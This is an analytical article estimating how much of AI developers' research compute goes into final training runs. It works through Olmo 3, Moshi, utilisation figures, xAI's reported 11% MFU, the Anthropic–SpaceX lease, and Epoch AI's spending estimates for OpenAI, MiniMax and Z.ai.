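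The 17.8% depends on which final runs are counted and whether synthetic data generation is included. The final runs include both sizes of the model, each in a version that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Counting only the larger reasoning model gives about 1.22 million GPU-hours, or 14.6%. The total leaves out the generation of synthetic training data, which Ai2 ran on AMD MI250X chips, whose hours aren't comparable. Energy use can be compared. Based on the carbon figures, the final runs used about 1.9 GWh, development 8.3 GWh and data generation 2.0 GWh. The final models' share of the energy is 16% if data generation counts as development, and 32% if it counts as part of making those models. Both counts are defensible, since some of the data went into the released models and some of the work only filtered out prompts.

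The account also gives weak evidence about utilisation. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours but 80.9% of the GPU energy, so an hour of development used about 8% less energy than an hour of a final run. Power is a poor guide to computation, as Enskat and Wiesner's tests showed, so the gap in FLOP could be much larger than 8%.

Moshi is a model that holds spoken conversations in real time, made by Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris. Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues its logs of 3,534 training runs. The whole project took over 3 million H100-hours, divided as follows:

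| Purpose | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including ideas later dropped | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final runs | Under 4% |

An ablation removes or changes one part of a model to measure what that part contributes. "Failed" here describes runs that performed so badly, because of bugs, wrong settings or unsuitable designs, that the team didn't use them even to choose settings. This differs from the "failed" label in a scheduler's log. These failed runs made up 42% of all runs. Most were short, and only 4 of the 1,472 used more than a GPU-year (one GPU running for a year).

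Novelty probably explains much of the gap between Moshi and Olmo 3. Moshi's text model followed established methods, and its final run took 15.5% of the model's total compute, close to Olmo 3's 17.8%. The share was 3.9% for pre-training the speech model, which had few precedents. Developers of text models can test ideas on small models and predict fairly well how they will behave at scale. Kyutai had no comparable way to predict results for speech, so it had to run more of its experiments at full size. López-Rauhut and colleagues add that Kyutai was a new laboratory, so its records include early work that an established one might have counted under a previous project.

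### Do experiments pay for themselves?

One defence of experimental compute is that it prevents expensive failures. The saving is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Let C be the GPU-hours of the large run, p the chance that an attempt fails, f the share of the run that a failed attempt wastes, and T the GPU-hours spent on tests beforehand. If the team tries until it succeeds, it can expect p/(1 − p) failed attempts, so:

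```
expected GPU-hours = T + C + C × f × p ÷ (1 − p)
```

Suppose a run needs 10 million GPU-hours, an untested attempt fails 30% of the time, and the team notices a failure halfway through on average. Tests that use 500,000 GPU-hours cut the chance of failure to 10%.

| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0 | 0.50 million |
| Successful run | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected loss from failed attempts | 2.14 million | 0.56 million |
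| Total | 12.14 million | 11.06 million |

The tests save about 1.1 million GPU-hours, and they would break even if they used 1.6 million, or 16% of the run. The inputs are invented. The saving depends on f as much as p, so a team that watches its runs closely and stops a bad one a tenth of the way through has much less to gain from testing.

Moshi's debugging was probably worthwhile by this measure. It took about 15 GPU-years, and the largest runs took more than five GPU-years each, so preventing the complete loss of three such runs would have saved at least as much compute. Jeon and colleagues recommend a test that uses even less compute, in which every job first runs briefly on a single GPU to catch simple errors. Small tests can still miss problems such as Solar Open's data-loading delay.

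Ai2 used 4.6 times as many GPU-hours to develop Olmo 3 as it did for the final runs, more than preventing failed runs can justify. Even if every failed attempt wasted a whole run and the experiments removed all risk of failure, untested attempts would have had to fail 82% of the time for the experiments to save as many GPU-hours as they used. That rate is implausible for a team that had already trained two generations of similar models.

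Most of those experiments were instead meant to improve the model. The team used 2.4 million GPU-hours to look for good mixtures of training data, while the final runs of that stage took only 62,000. If such a search finds a recipe that reaches the same quality with 20% less compute, it saves 2 million GPU-hours on a 10-million-GPU-hour run, and may save them again on the next model. I expect most of the experiments' value to come from such savings, but they are much harder to check because nobody trains the large model with the worse recipe for comparison.

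That difficulty is a reason not to count all exploration as productive. Someone learns something from almost any run, so a developer could defend every GPU-hour on these grounds. Some published examples look hard to defend this way. On Philly, 65 users accounted for more than 12,000 crashes from running out of CPU memory, and one engineer submitted a series of jobs with the same fault. Kyutai's ablations used roughly three times as much compute as its final runs. Most ran after the final model had been trained, so those can't have prevented a failure in it. López-Rauhut and colleagues think that smaller models or shorter runs could have answered most of the same questions. But the ablations let other laboratories see which parts of the design matter, and the same category includes safety work that Kyutai needed before release.

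A strict count might treat Moshi's failed runs and part of its ablations, perhaps 10% to 20% of the project, as waste. Design and tuning took a larger share, 71%, which covers both ideas that Kyutai adopted and ideas it dropped. Nobody can tell from Kyutai's logs which of the dropped ideas were worth trying.

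## Estimating compute from hardware and from spending

Few developers open their logs as Kyutai did. Outsiders usually have to work from whatever a company has disclosed, which may be the design of a model, a number of chips or a sum of money. Each calls for a different calculation:

```
From the model:     FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
From the hardware:  FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation
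From spending:      FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation
```

Utilisation has to match the hours it multiplies, so it should allow for stoppages and idle chips if the hours include them.

| Starting point | Best suited to | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Open models with a published design | Number of training tokens |
| Chips and time | Single runs on known hardware | Utilisation |
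| Spending | Closed companies and whole R&D programmes | What the money bought |

### Three calculations and their weak inputs

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens is a shortcut for adding up the operations in every layer. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of AI models, has a worked example of the full count for the original 2017 Transformer. A forward pass took about 310 million FLOP per token. Training processed 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion in total, and the backward pass tripled the work, which gives 7.0e18 FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.6e18 with all 213 million parameters, which is 38% too high because about 62 million of them are in embedding tables. Without those, it gives 6.8e18.

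Epoch AI prefers counting operations whenever a developer has published enough detail, because this needs no guess about utilisation. The usual obstacle is that developers of closed models seldom disclose the number of tokens. Counting also covers only the steps that produced the model, so it leaves out repeated steps, experiments and discarded answers. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately from the main training compute, so the main figure could miss much of the final run for a model like Beam, whose reinforcement learning may have taken more than twice the GPU-hours of its pre-training.

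The hardware method works when a developer gives the chips and the time. OpenAI reported that the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures, took about 2,500 days of a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 teraFLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%:

```
2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25e14 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP
```

Both the number format and the utilisation were assumptions, and a wrong format can cause a larger error than a wrong utilisation. MedBERT, a language model for medical records, trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not report the format. Epoch AI estimates that this alone could change the calculated compute by a factor of four.

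Estimating compute from spending is a last resort. Outsiders use this method for GPT-4.5 and for OpenAI's R&D budget, where more is known about the money than about the chips. It requires the same guess about utilisation as the hardware method, plus assumptions about price and chip type.

If even the spending is unknown, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the other model's score to estimate its compute. It advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

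### Where the 30–50% default comes from

Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large distributed training runs. If a developer doesn't report a figure, Epoch AI picks one by comparison with similar models from the same period. Its older guide suggested 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, and listed the evidence:

- OpenAI assumed 33% in its early estimates of training compute.
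- Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, thought about 40% achievable on A100s.
- Published measurements ran from 25% for GPT-3 to 39% for Google's GShard, and from 43% to 52% in the tests by Narayanan and colleagues.
- Google reported 56.5% for LaMDA, a conversation model, and up to 62% for the software it used.
- A draft report on AI timelines gave subjective estimates of 25% for large projects that try to optimise and 10% for those that don't try hard.

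Most of the higher figures describe pre-training from 2022 or earlier, by teams that set out to train fast and then published the result. Newer figures are lower: Beam averaged about 14% over the elapsed time of its pre-training and 7.7% in later training, and Denain and Wu assume 15–35%. The default is reasonable for a well-run pre-training job on a dense model, but it is probably too high for mixture-of-experts models and for runs with a lot of reinforcement learning. For exploratory research, the old guess of 10% looks closer.

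Epoch AI gives each estimate an error band. "Confident" means a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative", which is how Epoch AI grades its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI counts a utilisation guess within its default range of 30% to 50% as Confident, since the top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom. But assuming 40% for a run that averaged 14% would make the estimate 2.9 times too high, which is almost the full factor of 3 before any other error.

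### A check on two open models

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published both the compute and the GPU-hours for its largest version. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 3.8e25 FLOP for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives the same figure:

```
6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8e25 FLOP
```

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports a training time of 30.84 million H100-hours. At peak speed, those hours would give 30.84 million hours × 3,600 s/hour × 9.89e14 FLOP/s = 1.1e26 FLOP. The model's estimated training compute is about 3.8e25 FLOP, which implies an average utilisation of 35%. Including the attention term for sequences of 8,192 tokens raises the estimate by about 8%, to 4.1e25 FLOP, and the implied utilisation to 37%.

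Both figures are below the 38–43% MFU that Meta reported for particular cluster configurations. They are consistent with that range if it describes steady training and stoppages took up to a tenth of the time, which would lower it to 34–39%. This is only mild evidence that Meta's MFU excludes stoppages, because the 30.84 million hours may include work other than pre-training.

From the GPU-hours and Epoch AI's default utilisation range alone, an outsider would have estimated 3.3e25 to 5.5e25 FLOP, which contains the published value of 3.8e25. Multiplying chips by days would have been riskier. Meta described 54 days of pre-training on up to 16,384 chips, which is at most 21 million GPU-hours. Reaching the published value in that time would take an average utilisation of at least 50%, more than Meta reported for any configuration. The 54 days were presumably only part of the run.

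In Apertus, a more recent case, the larger model has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the shortcut gives 6.3e24 FLOP. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on chips with about the same peak as an H100, which implies 30% utilisation. The developers consider 8.8 million GPU-hours realistic once overheads are included, which lowers utilisation to 20%. Utilisation is therefore within Epoch AI's range or well below it, depending on which hours are counted.

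The spending method does worse on Llama 3.1. Renting 30.84 million H100-hours at $2 an hour would cost $62 million. An estimate based only on that sum, assuming prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour and an MFU of 15% to 35%, would range from 1.1e25 to 5.1e25 FLOP. Meta also trained the model on its own clusters, so there is no rental bill to start from.

### How far a budget can stretch

The table applies the same ranges to the $100 million budget from the earlier example, showing how much the result depends on the two guesses. It assumes H100s, the BF16 peak, and jobs that hold every chip throughout.

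| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | FLOP at 15% MFU | FLOP at 25% MFU | FLOP at 35% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 67 million | 3.6e25 | 5.9e25 | 8.3e25 |
| $2.00 | 50 million | 2.7e25 | 4.5e25 | 6.2e25 |
| $2.50 | 40 million | 2.1e25 | 3.6e25 | 5.0e25 |
| $3.00 | 33 million | 1.8e25 | 3.0e25 | 4.2e25 |

The highest estimate is 4.7 times the lowest. Price contributes a factor of 2 and MFU a factor of 2.3, so a more accurate price would narrow the estimate about as much as a more accurate MFU. Market prices have moved towards the top of this price range, and by mid-October 2026 the median advertised rate was above it.

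Owners of chips have no hourly price at all, and the cost they report depends on how they spread the purchase over time. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built, at $12.9 billion and about 276,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of peak speed, so a chip with twice the H100's peak counts as two. If the site ran all year, the capital cost per H100e-hour would be:

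| Accounting for the $12.9 billion | Cost per H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| All in the first year | $5.34 |
| Evenly over four years | $1.33 |
| Evenly over six years | $0.89 |

These figures exclude electricity, staff and interest. The chips deliver the same computation in all three cases, but an analyst who divided each year's capital spending by a rental price of $2 an hour would estimate 2.7 times the hours the chips could run in the first year, and none in the second.

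The price of rented compute depends on when a company signed its contract. Prices for one-year H100 contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so two companies can pay very different rates for identical GPU-hours. Urgency also raises the price. *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which costs more than its long-term capacity.

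The type of chip matters because newer chips give more FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year, but reports that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. When prices rise like this, an estimate that assumes the usual improvement and last year's prices will be too high.

Money can also buy capacity that goes unused. Brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say some AI startups have been quietly trying to offload servers they had committed to rent. Announced commitments are even less reliable. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, but Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of that as conditional or terminable. Dividing this total by a price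 per GPU-hour gives hours that nobody has used yet, some of which Anthropic may never buy.

A company's R&D expense includes salaries and other costs besides computing. If a quarter of a budget goes to staff, counting the whole budget as compute overstates the GPU-hours by a third. Part of a computing bill also pays for storage, networking and CPUs. Some hourly GPU rates include these and others exclude them, so the rate used to convert a bill into GPU-hours needs to cover the same items as the bill.

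### Whole fleets from power and chip sales

Outsiders can estimate the size of a company's entire chip fleet from its electricity capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) relies partly on power because OpenAI has disclosed its year-end data-centre capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Dividing capacity by the power each chip draws, including its share of the server and cooling, gives roughly the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for the building, which gives about 1,380 watts per chip.

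| End of year | OpenAI's power | If every chip were an H100 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 145,000 H100e | 103,000 H100e |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 436,000 H100e | 386,000 H100e |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.38 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e |

The simple conversion is 41% too high for 2023 and 21% too low for 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimates, which account for the mix of chips. OpenAI's early fleet included older chips that do less computation per watt, while its later fleet has many of NVIDIA's more efficient Blackwell chips. Its power tripled in 2025, but its peak computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold.

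Epoch AI checked its estimate against media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and found the two broadly consistent. They match only if the spending is divided by the average fleet over the year. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e, it averaged about 900,000, and $16 billion comes to $2.03 per H100e-hour. Dividing by the year-end fleet gives $1.05, which is implausibly low. For a company growing this fast, dividing a year's spending by the year-end chip count causes a factor-of-two error.

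Epoch AI also estimated the fleets of four other developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million |

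xAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two large data centres that Epoch AI has studied closely. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide for a different reason. Their parent companies own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, and neither has disclosed how it divides them among AI research, recommender systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

Chip sales can be used to estimate the world's total AI compute. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running by then, and if it takes two, about 12 million. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, so the five developers used 38% of the world's running AI compute with a one-quarter delay and 51% with a two-quarter delay. Epoch AI's conclusion that they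 probably used less than half depends partly on the assumed delay.

Counting chips by owner can credit compute to the wrong company, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. SpaceX earns more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Even a perfect count of chips in use would give only potential compute, because H100e measures peak speed. An idle chip counts as much as a busy one, and a fleet that mostly generates text for customers counts as much as one that trains models. OpenAI's average fleet of 900,000 H100e could have done about 2.8e28 FLOP in 2025 at peak, but only 2.8e27 to 9.8e27 at average utilisation of 10% to 35%. Utilisation could also change how companies rank. If OpenAI averaged 20% and Google DeepMind 23%, DeepMind's median fleet would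 have delivered more computation than OpenAI's, although it is 9% smaller.

### xAI's 11%

The best-known utilisation figure for a whole company is for xAI. In spring 2026, The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that xAI's MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks, across some 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The source was one person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called 11% appallingly low.

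An MFU of 11% doesn't by itself show how many of xAI's chips were idle. A fleet would average 11% if every chip ran at 11% of peak, or if half ran at 22% or just over a quarter ran at 40% while the rest were idle. A chip generating text for users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, would have a very low MFU even if it never stopped. Many readers nevertheless took the number to mean that xAI left 89% of its chips idle. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* makes this mistake, and Planet Earth and Beyond's *xAI Is Dying* cites the figure as proof that the data centre is mostly idle because few people use Grok.

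The memo's average may still include some idle time. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to researchers working in bursts, pausing to study results and decide what to run next. It doesn't specify whether the average covers those pauses, or whether it covers chips serving Grok.

The comparison with rivals is also imprecise. The rival researcher told The Information that most of xAI's competitors find it difficult to get past 40%, so 40% is a good result rather than an average. Wccftech nevertheless gives 43% for Meta's fleet and 46% for Google's. Meta's 43% is probably the Llama 3 figure, which describes one training job on 8,192 chips. A fairer comparison is the 20% average on NVIDIA's large internal clusters, although that average covered only the jobs that logged MFU. xAI's result is still poor by that comparison, but it is about half the NVIDIA average, whereas it is about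 a quarter of the figures given for rivals.

Reports name several causes. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 with two other sites more than ten miles away, and that an ageing network made the problem worse. Colossus 1 also mixes chip generations, with about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Tom's Hardware presents the time fast chips spend waiting for slow ones as the main reason for the 11%.

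The mix of chips can't explain that much. The H200 has the same peak performance as the H100, and the Blackwell chip in a GB200 has about 2.5 times as much, so the site's peak is about 250,000 H100e by Mirae's count. If every chip slowed to the pace of an H100, the site would perform like 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12%. That would reduce an MFU of 40% to about 35%.

Colossus 1 alone can't explain the 11% figure, which covers the whole company. It held about 276,000 of xAI's roughly 615,000 H100e, so even if it had delivered nothing, the other chips would have averaged only 20% utilisation. The rest of the fleet must therefore have had low utilisation too, unless the memo counted chips in some other way. Wccftech attributes the low figure to an immature network and software, which would affect every site, and reports that xAI was aiming for 50%.

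Even at 11% utilisation, the fleet's 615,000 H100e deliver about 5.8e24 FLOP a day. At that rate, they would take about a week to deliver the 3.8e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1's largest model. At 40%, they would take less than two days.

### What the Anthropic lease pays for

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, mainly to serve users of Claude. Serving needs much less coordination between chips than training, so the mixed hardware matters less. The deal looks like a rare chance to see what a large buyer pays per GPU-hour, but both the chips and the fee changed within months:

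| Terms as of | Capacity | Monthly fee |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May, Anthropic's announcement | Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Not given |
| June, SpaceX's prospectus | Colossus 1 and 2, about 325,000 GPUs | $1.25 billion |
| October, Anthropic's registration statement | Not given as a number of chips | About $3.1 billion once all capacity arrives |

The terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* pairs the monthly $1.25 billion with 220,000 GPUs, although the deal had already grown to include part of Colossus 2. At 730 hours a month, this works out to $7.78 per GPU-hour for 220,000 GPUs, or $5.27 for 325,000.

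Even $5.27 isn't comparable with an H100 price, because the extra 105,000 chips are presumably Blackwell, the only kind Colossus 2 uses. If each counts as 2.5 H100e, the lease covers about 540,000 H100e and the price is about $3.20 per H100e-hour. That is about a third above the $2.35 that one-year H100 contracts cost in March, a much smaller premium than $7.78 implies. The fee also pays for processors, storage and networking, according to the prospectus wording in Robonomics' *SpaceX*.

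Mirae's analysts started from the hardware instead. They applied hourly lease rates to the chips in Colossus 1 and valued the site at $5–6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per GPU-hour. Again, that total is not directly comparable with the $15 billion a year in the prospectus, because the two figures cover different sets of chips.

The October terms don't give a price per GPU-hour, because Cape Fear Advisors give no chip count for the $3.1 billion. That figure applies once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Dividing it by the 325,000 GPUs from June gives $13 per GPU-hour, so Anthropic has almost certainly rented many more chips. The headline total of $120.5 billion doesn't give a price either, because it is a ceiling on spending through 2029, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* points out, and either company can cancel with 90 days' notice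 once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

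## How OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai divide research and training, in dollars and in FLOP

To work out the share of a developer's R&D compute that goes into final training runs, outsiders usually have to compare figures in different units. Total R&D compute comes from company accounts, in dollars, while the compute of most final runs comes from model designs, in FLOP. Epoch AI has combined these figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

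### The three estimates

Epoch AI published its estimate for OpenAI in 2025. In March 2026, Denain and Wu added MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange that January.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Spending window | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
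| Release dates of the models counted | April 2024–March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
| Source of the total | Press reports on investor documents | Listing documents | Listing documents |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The last row is the share multiplied by the total. The release dates start three months after the spending does, to allow for the time between training a model and releasing it.

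Denain and Wu reversed the spending calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, converting the FLOP of each final run into dollars. They repeated this 50,000 times with random draws of the price (mostly $1.50 to $3 an hour) and the MFU (mostly 15% to 35% for pre-training). Each draw used the same price and MFU for all the models, so an error in either doesn't average out across them.

MiniMax's share, excluding its video models, is 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, or a factor of 1.9 in each direction. The price and MFU ranges alone would produce a factor of about 2, so those two guesses account for nearly all of the stated uncertainty. If the estimate for Z.ai is about as uncertain, its 12.3% could be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

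### The cost of GPT-4.5

OpenAI's figure depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the model's cluster and training time than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips, the days of training and the price. The chip count comes from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third-party estimate. Epoch AI thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

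The low and high columns below are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle column is their geometric mean, which is the median if each input is log-normally distributed.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| GPU-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

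The three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. If they vary independently, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the cost are about $205 million and $750 million. GPT-4.5 alone would then account for 4% to 15% of the $5 billion, with a middle value of 7.8%.

The other OpenAI models add about $80 million, taking the middle values of their compute estimates, an MFU of 30% and $2.12 an hour. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP, GPT-4o mini between 1e24 and 1e25, and the video model Sora Turbo between 1e24 and 1e26. It assumes that the reasoning models (o1 and its relatives) took 1% to 30% of the compute of the models they started from. The total for all OpenAI models is $470 million, or 9.4% of R&D compute spending, close to the published 9.6%.

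### What the totals include

The press reports behind OpenAI's $5 billion give three figures for 2024: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users), and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Amortising a cost means charging it to the accounts in instalments. Epoch AI assumed two instalments, so it doubled the $1 billion to get the research compute OpenAI bought that year, and added the $3 billion for training. The result changes with the number of years:

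| Years of amortisation | Research compute bought in 2024 | Total R&D compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $4 billion | 12.0% |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| 3 | $3 billion | $6 billion | 8.0% |
| 4 | $4 billion | $7 billion | 6.9% |

Doubling also assumes that none of the $1 billion was an instalment for research compute bought in 2023. If some of it was, OpenAI bought less in 2024 than Epoch AI estimated. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their 2024 figures include projections for the last quarter.

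Audited accounts that leaked in June 2026 allow a partial check of the $5 billion figure. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts OpenAI's total R&D expense at $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Financial Times verified the documents. Of the 2025 expense, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models. If Microsoft received the same 55% share in 2024, that would be $4.3 billion and would put final runs at about 11%. The $5 billion therefore looks about right, although R&D expense also depends on how OpenAI amortises its costs.

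The totals for the two Chinese companies come from official documents, but Epoch AI's figures for them don't match. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI gives MiniMax $142 million of R&D compute for the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those three quarters plus the last quarter of 2024, which would leave nothing for the extra quarter. For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025. Denain and Wu's $216 million also covers the previous half-year, which would leave only $33 million for that period. Z.ai's spending could have grown that fast, but more likely one of the periods is mislabelled or the two calculations include different costs.

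A correction could be substantial. If MiniMax spent as much in the last quarter of 2024 as in an average quarter of 2025, its total would be $189 million and its share would fall from 22.6% to 17%. If Z.ai spent half as much in late 2024 as in early 2025, its total would be about $275 million and its share would be just under 10%.

Z.ai's total also leaves out the cost of the hardware it owns, because the listing documents report only what it paid other companies for computing services used in R&D. Denain and Wu think Z.ai relied mainly on such services, while MiniMax used only these. The cost of Z.ai's final runs is calculated from their FLOP, so it covers those runs wherever they took place. Any research on Z.ai's own servers would therefore make the 12.3% share too high. If those servers had added 20% to the total, the share would be 10%.

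### MiniMax's video model

MiniMax's high share depends on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. The company disclosed too little to count the model's FLOP precisely, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn them more.

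Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run compute, but its estimated cost of $18 million is 56% of the implied $32 million total for final runs. Some of this gap may arise because medians from a simulation don't have to add up. Assuming the other models cost about $17 million in total, final runs took 16% of R&D compute spending if Hailuo 02 cost $5 million and 48% if it cost $51 million.

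Leaving out the Hailuo models gives the 12.2% mentioned earlier. Denain and Wu point out that this is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute equalled its share of revenue, removing it from both the numerator and the denominator would give 18%.

A developer behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, through publications and rumours or by training on the output of their models. It should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The range for Hailuo 02 is also wide enough that MiniMax may not differ from Z.ai at all.

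Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues more confidently, from the same two companies, that learning from rivals is not enough to remove the cost of experiments. That is a fair reading for now, but it isn't independent evidence. Much of what it counts as experiments could be other work, such as generating synthetic data or training models the companies never released.

### Two ranges for reinforcement learning

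Denain and Wu put the MFU of reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in the main text, but at 1% to 10% in the appendix, which describes the simulation. The published shares probably come from the appendix range.

The choice of range matters for any model with a lot of reinforcement learning. The middle of the first range is 10% and the middle of the second, the appendix range, is about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the second. For a model with 1e24 FLOP of pre-training at an MFU of 23% and a tenth as much reinforcement learning, the final run costs 40% more under the appendix range. The 7.7% that Reflection measured in Beam's later training falls within both ranges.

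A smaller problem affects the estimate for MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample trained in FP8. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 teraFLOP/s, which appears to be the FP8 peak of the slower PCIe version of the chip. Their BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s is for the main version, whose FP8 peak is 1,979. Using the lower FP8 peak raises the estimated cost of MiniMax-M2 by 31%.

### From a share of spending to a share of FLOP

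All these percentages are shares of spending. If research gets fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs, as Denain and Wu caution, final runs take a larger share of the computation than of the budget.

The size of the correction depends on the utilisation ratio k. Let D be total R&D compute spending, s the share spent on final runs, and e the FLOP that a dollar buys in a final run. A dollar spent on other work then buys k × e FLOP.

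```
FLOP in final runs  = s × D × e
FLOP in other work  = (1 − s) × D × k × e

final runs' share of FLOP = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × k)
```

D and e cancel, so the answer depends only on s and k. The shares below are calculated from Denain and Wu's spending shares and are not estimates they published.

| k | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| 1 (same as spending) | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
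| 0.65 | 14% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 37% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 54% | 36% |
| k at which final runs reach half | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The last row comes from setting the share to one half, which gives k = s ÷ (1 − s). When k is larger than that, final runs account for less than half of FLOP, as well as less than half of spending.

### Which values of k are plausible

Final runs could have reached half of OpenAI's FLOP only if the rest of its R&D compute was extremely inefficient. If the final runs had an MFU of 35%, the rest would have needed to average 3.7%, a third of the 11% reported for xAI. Z.ai's other work would have needed to average 4.9%, which also seems unlikely. For MiniMax the figure is 10%, which is low for research but possible, so final runs could have taken about half of its FLOP.

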